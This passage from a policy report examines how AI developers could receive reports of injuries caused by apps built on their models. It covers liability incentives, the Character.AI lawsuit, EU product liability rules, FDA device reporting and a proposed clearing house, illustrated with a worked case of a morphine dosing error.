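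A duty to report known injuries can discourage companies from investigating complaints. The company would otherwise lose nothing by investigating a vague complaint from a clinic, but under the duty, confirming that the app hurt someone costs it at least $70,000, so a dishonest manager might prefer not to investigate. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by also penalising companies for injuries they should have discovered.

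### The developer's case for not knowing

The developer's lawyers could make a similar argument against inviting reports:

1. Courts often hold a company liable only if it knew, or should have known, about a danger.
2. A report tells the developer about a danger.
3. The developer can't investigate and fix everything that people report.
4. So a reporting channel will leave the developer with a list of dangers that it knew about and didn't fix.

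Suppose a new channel brings in 10,000 reports a year and staff resolve 9,000 of them. The 1,000 unresolved reports would be very useful to anyone suing the developer. Without the channel, the developer could say it had never heard of those problems.

OpenAI has used a defence of this kind for its own product. In September 2026 it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged a mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company argued it couldn't have known what the shooter planned. That argument would have been harder to make if somebody had reported the plans to OpenAI beforehand.

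How much ignorance helps depends on the legal claim:

| Type of claim | What the developer must have known | Does ignorance help? |
|---|---|---|
| Aiding and abetting another company's wrongdoing | It actually knew of the wrongdoing | Yes |
| Negligence | It knew or should have known of the danger | Only if a careful company wouldn't have known either |
| Strict liability for a defective product | Nothing | No |

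In a negligence case, a developer that sells its model to medical companies might look careless if it gives them no way to report injuries. But the injured person has to prove the carelessness. Williams and colleagues point out that plaintiffs know much less than developers about how foundation models work and how people use them, and a developer that collects no reports has fewer documents to hand over. So the lawyers' argument has some practical force even under a "should have known" standard.

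### Google and the Character.AI lawsuit

In a prominent American case on component makers, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. The company makes Character.AI, an app in which people talk to AI characters. Garcia also sued Google, alleging that the model behind the app originated there. Character Technologies' founders had worked at Google on a language model called LaMDA.

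In May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), let the claims against Google as a component maker go forward. At that stage the court had to treat Garcia's allegations as true. It described two ways in which a component maker can be liable for harm from the finished product:

- The component is itself defective and causes the harm.
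- The component maker substantially participates in building the component into the product, which makes the product defective and causes the harm.

Google wouldn't have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and provided computing power the app couldn't exist without. The court found this enough to support a claim of substantial participation. It contrasted this with an earlier case, in which a company's work designing car seats with the carmaker didn't amount to substantial participation.

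Google rejected this account. In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, a spokesperson says that the two companies are entirely separate and that Google didn't create any component of the app.

The component claim didn't depend on what Google knew, so ignorance would not have defeated it. But the claim that Google aided and abetted Character Technologies required actual knowledge, and the court said that even recklessness in not knowing wouldn't be enough. Garcia could pursue that claim partly because Google's employees had allegedly researched the dangers of its models and described them in internal reports. A lawyer could conclude from this that both safety research and reports from deployers are legally risky.

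The ruling might also make developers wary of working closely with deployers, even though engineers who help design a deployer's product are the people most likely to hear when it hurts someone. The court noted that routine business services don't count as substantial assistance, whereas Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs. A developer that sells standard API access to thousands of companies is therefore in a safer position than one whose engineers help design a product.

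In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle this and several similar lawsuits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The parties agreed to settle before any trial could establish whether Google had supplied a defective component. Google's ties to Character Technologies were also unusually close, so the 2025 ruling is only weak evidence of how a court would treat a developer whose customer signed up online with a credit card.

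### The EU's new rules on defective products

European law will soon give developers less reason to avoid learning about problems with their products. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, explicitly treats software as a product, and someone injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove that its maker was careless. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 8, 2026.

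The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the whole product defective. A component can be a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions, and a model that an app reaches through an API seems to qualify. If the model overlooked the morphine patient's kidney result, the patient could therefore claim from both the app company and the developer, and recover the full amount from either. The doctor's failure to notice the mistake wouldn't reduce what the companies owe the patient.

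A developer can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is objective, so a developer gains nothing by leaving its own reports unread. A pharmacist could have found the kidney error with a hundred test questions, which would make the defence hard to use.

Another defence gives the developer a reason to find out what happened. A component maker isn't liable if the defect was due to the design of the finished product or to instructions from that product's maker. If the app dropped the kidney result before sending the request, the developer would want to prove it, and would need the log or the app company's cooperation to do so.

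The directive also makes it riskier to hide evidence. Once a patient presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. Software makers can also be liable for failing to supply updates needed for safety while the product remains under their control. A developer that could have corrected its model might therefore be liable even if the fault appeared only after release.

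These rules cover only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, so a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool would have to rely on other laws. The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so its effect on an open-weight model depends partly on how and why the developer released it.

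Contracts can still affect who ends up paying. They can't limit the patient's rights, but OpenAI's standard contract makes customers cover its costs, without a cap, when someone sues over their applications. If national law allows this, OpenAI could pay the patient and then recover the money from the app company. That lowers the developer's risk from reports, but only if the app company can afford to pay.

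### How online platforms handle notice

Online platforms have faced a version of this problem for decades. Under US copyright law, a website generally isn't liable for an infringing video uploaded by a user if it doesn't know about the video and removes it promptly after finding out. This rule alone would reward websites for ignoring complaints, but a website must also appoint an agent to receive complaints in order to be protected.

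The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar exemption for illegal content and requires hosts to give people a way to report it. Hosts don't lose the exemption merely because they look for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith. These rules reduce the legal risk of looking for problems and make it difficult for a host to avoid hearing about them.

The comparison with foundation models is imperfect. A developer may have to retrain a model to remove one kind of bad answer, whereas a website can just delete a video. The model also produced the wrong dose itself, but users made the website's video. If a law protected developers until someone told them about a fault, they would not be liable to patients harmed before then.

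Section 230, the main US law protecting online platforms, generally shields them from liability for what other people post, even after a complaint. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, notes that no party had yet seriously raised Section 230 as a defence in a case about AI-generated text. AI companies have a reason to avoid the question, because a court might rule that the law doesn't protect them. Plaintiffs avoid it too, by arguing that a chatbot is a badly designed product.

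### Bills that would make knowledge more or less costly

In March 2026, the White House recommended that states not hold developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their models. If states followed this advice, developers could have less reason to look for scammers. It shouldn't affect the morphine case, because the doctor used the app lawfully, but Tran warns that it can be hard to separate a user's conduct from a flaw in the product's design.

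An Illinois bill would affect feedback more directly. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), the bill would protect frontier developers from liability for "critical harms" if they did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and met other conditions. An unanswered warning from a deployer could then prove that a developer was reckless, so developers would have good reason to avoid such warnings unless the law also required them to collect and answer them. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass. A rival bill, SB 3261, would make developers liable when their models cause a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

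Most proposals in Congress would increase liability. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties are seeking civil and criminal liability when people or agents misuse advanced models. In October, a House Democrat released a draft bill that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate leaders were also negotiating a duty of care, but only for catastrophic risks. That duty probably wouldn't cover a single dosing error, and the same bill would override state AI laws.

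The EU has no separate law on liability for AI. The European Commission proposed one in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new one in October, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough. Until they settle this, claims that fall outside the Product Liability Directive, such as the job applicant's, will depend largely on national law.

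### What developers gain from reports

The lawyers' argument leaves out the benefits of knowing about failures. Reports show a developer where its model fails in real use, which is hard to learn any other way if the developer doesn't train on its customers' data. The developer can turn a report that the model ignores kidney function into a test that every later version has to pass. Correcting the model once could prevent injuries in many apps, along with the lawsuits that would follow.

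A private report can also protect a developer's reputation. If FoloToy had told OpenAI about Kumma's answers in the summer of 2025, the two companies might have fixed the bear before PIRG bought one. Instead, newspapers around the world linked OpenAI to a teddy bear that talked about sex. A developer that wants hospitals as customers has even more to lose from a news story linking its model to an overdose.

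The evidence that developers prefer not to know is mixed. OpenAI pays outsiders for some safety reports, and Anthropic accepts reports of wrong answers from anyone. However, most of the channels they have built concern their own products or dangerous misuse, where they would face public pressure to act anyway. Both companies could also easily require deployers to report serious injuries, but their standard terms don't. Fear of liability might explain this, but so might the cost of handling reports or a wish not to burden customers.

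Staying ignorant also does little to protect a large developer from lawsuits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counted 13 new complaints against the company in a single week of October, eight of them from state attorneys general. If lawsuits are likely anyway, it helps to hear about an injury early. A developer that learns of the morphine overdose within days can save the log for its defence. If it first hears from the family's lawyer two years later, it may even have retired the model.

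## Proposals for better channels, and the objections to them

A company that fixes its own app after an injury has little reason to tell the developer of the underlying model. Some proposals would require the company to send a report. Others would make reports easier to trace, or have developers learn more about their customers before anything goes wrong. Required reporting has the longest record. American hospitals have had to tell manufacturers about injuries from medical devices since the 1990s.

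### How hospitals report to device makers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out who has to report a problem, to whom and how soon:

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital or similar facility | A death | The FDA and the manufacturer | 10 work days |
| Hospital or similar facility | A serious injury | The manufacturer, or the FDA if nobody knows the manufacturer | 10 work days |
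| Importer | A death or serious injury | The FDA and the manufacturer | 30 days |
| Importer | A malfunction that could kill or seriously injure someone if it happened again | The manufacturer | 30 days |
| Manufacturer | Any of these | The FDA | 30 days, or 5 work days if the danger needs urgent action |

A hospital must report a death once information "from any source" reasonably suggests that a medical device may have contributed to it, according to FindLaw's copy of the regulation. The hospital doesn't have to prove that the device was at fault. Its report must include what it reasonably knows about the patient and the outcome, including the patient's age and weight, according to *If I am a user facility, what information must I submit* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Doctors' offices are exempt, and hospitals don't have to report a malfunction that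 hurt nobody.

If the medication app counts as a medical device and the clinic is more than a doctor's office, the clinic would have to tell the app company about the morphine overdose. The app company is the manufacturer, and the model's developer only supplies a part. The FDA's list of duties doesn't include reporting the overdose to a parts supplier.

A rule for AI products would therefore need one more step, and the importer's duty is a good pattern for it. An importer, which sits between the manufacturer and the hospital, must send the manufacturer a copy of any injury report it makes to the FDA, as eCFR's *If I am an importer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* explains. A similar rule could require a deployer to notify the model's developer whenever the deployer learns that its product may have contributed to a death or serious injury.

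Williams and colleagues list rules that lawmakers could impose on companies that modify models, including a requirement to monitor and record safety incidents and report them to the model's developer. They also suggest voluntary guidance advising these companies to build only on models whose developers accept incident reports. That would give developers a commercial reason to open a reporting channel, but only if enough customers followed the advice.

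### What the FDA found when it checked

In late 2015 the FDA inspected 17 hospitals and found that 12 hadn't reported deaths or injuries properly. KFF Health News' *FDA Faults 12 Hospitals For Failing To Disclose Injuries, Deaths* describes delays of 10 and 18 months in reporting two deaths at Massachusetts General Hospital. A patient at a California hospital died after an infection that tests linked to 14 other infections from contaminated scopes. The hospital didn't tell the FDA or the manufacturer about the death.

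The FDA had picked hospitals with known safety problems, so 12 out of 17 isn't a national rate. However, the head of its device centre thought these hospitals were not unusual, and said staff often didn't know the rules. The FDA published the violations and planned no further action.

Surveys suggest that underreporting is common. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health professionals and found that about 45% had come across harm or problems involving a medical device, but only about 17% had ever reported any. Results varied widely between surveys. *Challenges and dynamics in reporting medical device incidents* mentions possible reasons for underreporting, such as fear of blame, uncertainty about what counts, and doubt that reporting achieves anything.

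*National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024* puts the share of reports in the FDA's database that come from medical institutions at only about 0.5%, but this figure can understate how much hospitals report. Hospitals must send reports of serious injuries to the manufacturer, which then reports to the FDA, so injury reports from a hospital that follows the rules appear in the database as the manufacturer's.

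Manufacturers report far more, though often late. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* summarises a study of 4.4 million reports from manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022. About 71% arrived on time, 14% were late, and the rest had missing or invalid dates. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, so a regulator could fix much of the problem by pressing a few companies. The researchers said the FDA often uses the database in its safety decisions despite these gaps.

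The same would probably happen if deployers had a duty to report. Some would report late and others not at all, especially if they expected no penalty. But even a few honest reports would help developers, since no deployer is known to have given the first warning in any of the six public cases since 2021.

### Where device reports fail for AI

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, assessed how well the FDA's system works for devices that use AI. They matched 823 such devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. These counts don't show that the two products are dangerous, because the database doesn't record how often people use each device, and the makers of these two may be more careful about reporting.

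Many reports also contained too little detail to be investigated. None included the location of the event, and about a third had no date. Manufacturers sometimes tried to get more details but failed because the user had stopped replying.

Another problem is that the FDA sorts reports into deaths, injuries and malfunctions. These categories suit a pump that stops working, but an AI product may work well for most patients and badly for one group, and Babic and colleagues say the usual idea of a malfunction doesn't describe this well. In the case of the kidney error, an engineer who opened the medication app would find nothing broken, and most of its doses would be right. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* adds that the standard naming system for devices has no codes for AI, so researchers have to search for many of these reports by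 hand.

### What a report should contain

Several organisations have drafted standard formats for reporting AI incidents. Sidhu and colleagues compare the European Commission's template with frameworks from the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries) and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

| | European Commission | OECD | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
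| Details of the system | Product numbers and software versions | How people use it, how autonomous it is, and whether several systems interacted | Technical documents about the system, model and data |
| Cause | A short first account, with the root cause in a later report | Whether AI was the direct cause or a contributing factor, and whether the failure was in the data, model or system | Detailed categories from the start |
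| Harm | Mainly to users | To many groups, including children and businesses | Also how often it happens and whether anyone can remedy it |

The OECD's distinction between a failure in the model and one in the wider system is the most useful for a developer, but an app company often can't tell which of the two failed. The technical documents CSET proposes including would normally identify the model. A small app company could easily attach the developer's published documents, but it might have none of its own.

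CSET's researchers want companies to report all incidents, including near misses. A pharmacist who catches three wrong doses could then warn the developer before anyone gets hurt. Sidhu and colleagues point out that this would mean more work for companies and authorities. One compromise would be to require companies to report serious injuries immediately and summarise near misses periodically. The FDA already lets some manufacturers summarise malfunctions every quarter.

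The app company could also report to the developer in two stages. The first notice would need only the product, the model and version, how the app reached the model, the request ID, the date, and what happened to the patient. The company could mark anything it didn't know as unknown, and send the exchange and its own findings later. The first notice would take little time to prepare, and the developer would still know which log to save.

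### Collecting information before anyone complains

Even a perfect reporting form can't capture harm that the injured person doesn't notice. Someone rejected by a biased hiring tool sees only their own rejection and can't compare it with other applicants' results. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen et al., 2025) argues that developers and deployers should therefore gather information about fairness without waiting for reports.

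Under one proposal, developers would disclose which companies they supply. Deployers would disclose what their products do, which social groups use them and how they adapt to each user, and would test the products before and after release. Developers and deployers could share much of this information privately with auditors, researchers or regulators. The proposal would help someone connect similar failures in a hiring tool and a housing app that share a model, but it doesn't specifically require a deployer to notify the developer.

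Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and campaign groups, published *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, by Pratt and Tanjaya. The report recommends that companies share usage information, support research on social effects, report incidents and policy violations, and publish summaries of user feedback. Pratt and Tanjaya think deployers may be best placed to collect usage information, and developers to combine it. Their review found that developers already monitor for abuse and collect feedback, but rarely publish summaries of either.

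Pratt and Tanjaya developed these recommendations through a workshop, working groups and a review of current practice. Their work is good evidence of what companies do and what experts want, but it doesn't show that more documentation prevents injuries. They also found that companies blame one another when they haven't agreed who is responsible for collecting the information. Partnership on AI's *Tech Industry Leaders Can Shape Responsible AI Beyond Model Deployment* asks companies to start voluntarily, because governments are moving slowly and most knowledge of harm comes from investigative reporting.

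Collecting more information can hurt people. Raman and colleagues warn that records of users' social groups could expose people such as noncitizens to surveillance, and that heavy paperwork would favour large companies. They propose limiting the data, storing it separately, and basing the duties on how severe the possible harm is, how many people it could affect, who they are, and whether they can avoid the product.

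Raman and colleagues also criticise New York City's law on hiring tools for exempting tools with human oversight, because studies show that such oversight often fails to prevent bias. A similar exemption in a reporting law would exclude the medication app, since a doctor reviewed its recommended morphine dose and still followed it.

### A clearing house for reports

A clearing house would receive reports about any AI product and pass each one to every developer whose model might be involved. It could work like this:

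1. Each deployer confidentially registers its product and the models inside it, and updates the entry when it changes models.
2. Anyone can report harm by naming the product.
3. Staff remove duplicates, ask for missing details and look up the model.
4. They send the report to the deployer and the developer, and ask other developers to test for the same fault if it could affect their models.
5. The recipients have to reply within a set time and say what they did.

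The patient's daughter could then report the morphine overdose without knowing whose model produced the advice, and the app company wouldn't have to tell the public which model it uses.

Pratt and Tanjaya propose part of this when they recommend that companies throughout the supply chain systematically report incidents to a third party. One of their examples is the programme that gives publicly known software vulnerabilities a common identifier. The 2025 plan for flaw disclosure by Longpre and co-authors also included coordination between developers, mainly for problems that researchers find. A clearing house for injuries would also have to handle medical details and unclear causes.

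Some evidence from other fields is encouraging. Stein and colleagues note that investigations by transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths, though only in high-income countries, and that incident reporting in health care works best when it leads to standard corrective actions. That is a strong reason to require a reply in the fifth step, since a database that nobody has to act on would be much less useful.

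The clearing house could limit the damage from leaks by sending technical details only to the companies that need them and publishing the rest as totals. Funding it is harder. Stein and colleagues say that industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives, and that complete confidentiality can set companies' interests against public safety. A public body funded by a fee on developers could be more independent, but creating one would require a law.

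Governments could build on work that Pratt and Tanjaya wanted them to do anyway: committing money to monitoring by September 2025, drafting plans for tracking incidents by March 2026, and monitoring how people use the most capable models by March 2027.

### Asking more of customers in risky uses

Developers could ask customers what they are building before giving them access, a check that banks call "know your customer". Williams and colleagues suggest it as a possible requirement before a company can modify a model. For instance, a developer might have to refuse a customer that had broken the rules before, although that would need a central register of offenders.

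These checks are meant to keep out dangerous customers. A developer that wants feedback could use a less strict version that asks what the product does, who uses it, whether it affects anyone's health, money or job, and whom to contact about a safety problem. Of the five developers that PIRG's researchers signed up with, only Anthropic asked anything like this.

The developer could then test its model on the kinds of questions that medical apps ask, and would know whom to call at each company if it found an error.

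Yearly renewal would keep the answers up to date. Some companies would lie, but that matters less here than when the aim is to catch criminals, because an honest company with a faulty product usually has no reason to hide that its business is in medicine. The developer's form still wouldn't reach customers who buy through a cloud host or router unless that intermediary asked the same questions and passed on the answers.

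### Regulating companies that modify models

Lawmakers could also regulate downstream developers directly. Williams and colleagues think this may eventually be necessary for some of them, because a company that fine-tunes a model can weaken its safeguards without the original developer's knowledge. Under direct regulation, a regulator could act against that company instead of asking the original developer to end its access to the model.

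There are many companies to regulate. More than 1,000 organisations used Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, in early 2023, and more than 18,000 did by the end of that year. Williams and colleagues would limit the rules to companies that modify an already regulated model and either knowingly make significant changes to its safeguards or have other reasons to think they have created an unacceptable risk. These companies would have to register with an authority and show that the risk was acceptable or that they had reduced it.

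The proposal would do little to improve feedback. Neither of its two main duties is to tell the developer about an injury, and the medication company probably wouldn't meet the test, even if its drug table and software count as a modification. The proposal also doesn't cover companies that use a model without modifying it.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance and rules for the original developers, and adding rules for downstream developers if modified models cause enough harm. This order is sensible, but it depends on knowing which harms involved modified models. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable examples of such harms, partly because the press seldom reports which model a product used or whether anyone had modified it. Lawmakers would need better incident reports to judge whether the stricter rules were justified.

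### Privacy, cost, poor reports, rivals and open weights

The patient's privacy matters in all of these systems. A developer investigating the overdose needs the patient's age, weight and kidney result, which determine the right dose, but not a name or address. Removing the name may not make the patient anonymous, especially in a small town, and Sidhu and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes identify people from supposedly anonymous data. The app company should send only what affects the answer, and the developer should delete it after the investigation. Automated analysis that hides individual conversations can't replace this exchange, because an engineer has to see the exact figures.

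Small companies would find the paperwork harder than large ones would, but they could easily handle a duty to report only the serious injuries they already know about. An app company with two such injuries a year might spend a day on the reports. A duty to monitor every user and publish audits could require several employees. Exempting small companies completely would be a mistake, since a company with ten staff can advise thousands of doctors.

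Developers worry about a flood of bad reports. Suppose a clearing house received 5,000 reports a year and only 250 involved a fault in a model. If a first check took 20 minutes, checking all 5,000 would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person. Investigating the 250 real faults would take far more work than finding them. Chatbots could multiply the number of reports, but software could also group duplicates and check whether the request IDs exist. Microsoft's study of its own AI services found fewer false alarms in people's reports than in those from automatic monitors, so there's no reason to assume that most reports would be worthless.

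Deployers that compete with their supplier raise the most awkward objection. A developer that sells its own medical assistant would learn from a report where a rival's app fails, and perhaps which hospitals use it. A contract could let only the developer's safety staff see the report and forbid them to share it with the product team, but the deployer could not easily check that they complied. A clearing house is a better answer because it could remove the names of the app and the hospital before passing on the exchange, though the developer might still recognise the app from its instructions.

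Open-weight models are easier to include in a reporting system than in monitoring, because a deployer or a clearing house can send the developer a report even though the developer can't see the traffic. The developer can't replace copies that people have already downloaded, but it can publish a warning and a corrected version. Williams and colleagues recommend clear version numbers so that everyone knows which copy they have. Pratt and Tanjaya want developers of open models to agree with app companies and hosting services on realistic duties for monitoring incidents and policy violations. Customer checks at sign-up would hardly work, because anyone can pass on a copy of the weights.

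### The overdose under the two best designs

The notice duty and the clearing house are the most promising proposals because both can give the developer details of an actual injury. The others mostly help a developer know its customers or look for faults in advance.

Suppose the law gives the clinic 10 work days to tell the app company, as the FDA gives hospitals. The app company then has two work days to send the developer a short first notice and 10 to send a full report. The app uses the developer's own API, which keeps ordinary logs for 30 days. Even if everyone waits until the last moment, the developer learns of the injury in time:

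| Day | What happens | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| 0, a Monday | The app displays the wrong dose | Nothing unusual |
| 1 | The patient is in intensive care, and the clinic suspects the dose | Nothing |
| 15 | The clinic tells the app company | Nothing |
| 17 | The app company sends the first notice | That its model may have contributed to an injury, and which request to look at |
| 29 | The app company sends the full report | What the doctor typed, what the app sent and displayed, and which drug table it used |
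| 30 | The developer would normally delete the log | It has already saved a copy |

If the app company had 30 days to report, as an importer does under the FDA's rules, the notice could arrive on day 45, 15 days after the developer had deleted the log. So the first notice is more urgent than the full report. The app company should also keep its own copy of each exchange for at least six months, in case the clinic takes weeks to suspect the app or a cloud host holds the log.

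The developer can use the full report to find out where the mistake happened and what it can change:

- If the model ignored the kidney result, engineers can run the request 100 times to see how often it does so. They can warn other medical customers the same week, test later versions for the error, and retrain the model.
- If the app dropped the kidney result, the app company has to fix its software. The developer could still train the model to ask about kidney function before it suggests a dose of morphine.
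- If the drug table was out of date, the app company has to replace it, and the developer can tell other customers to check theirs.
- If the doctor typed the figure into the wrong box, the app company can redesign the form or add a check for implausible values. The developer may have nothing to correct.

A clearing house would add most when the notice duty fails or several developers' models have the same fault. Suppose the same kind of kidney error injures 30 patients a year across 40 apps, and clinics report a fifth of the cases. If all 40 apps use one developer's model and the app makers obey the notice duty, that developer gets all six reports and can see the pattern without a clearing house. But if the apps use three developers' models, each developer might get two reports and treat them as isolated mistakes. The clearing house would have all six, and could ask the three developers to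 test their models on the same dosing questions.

The clearing house could also help if the app company didn't report the overdose. The clinic or the patient's daughter could report it directly, and the clearing house could look up the model and contact the developer the same day. Its staff would still have to get the exchange from the app company, so the law would need to let them demand it. Neither design would help if the doctor blamed the symptoms of the overdose on the patient's illness.
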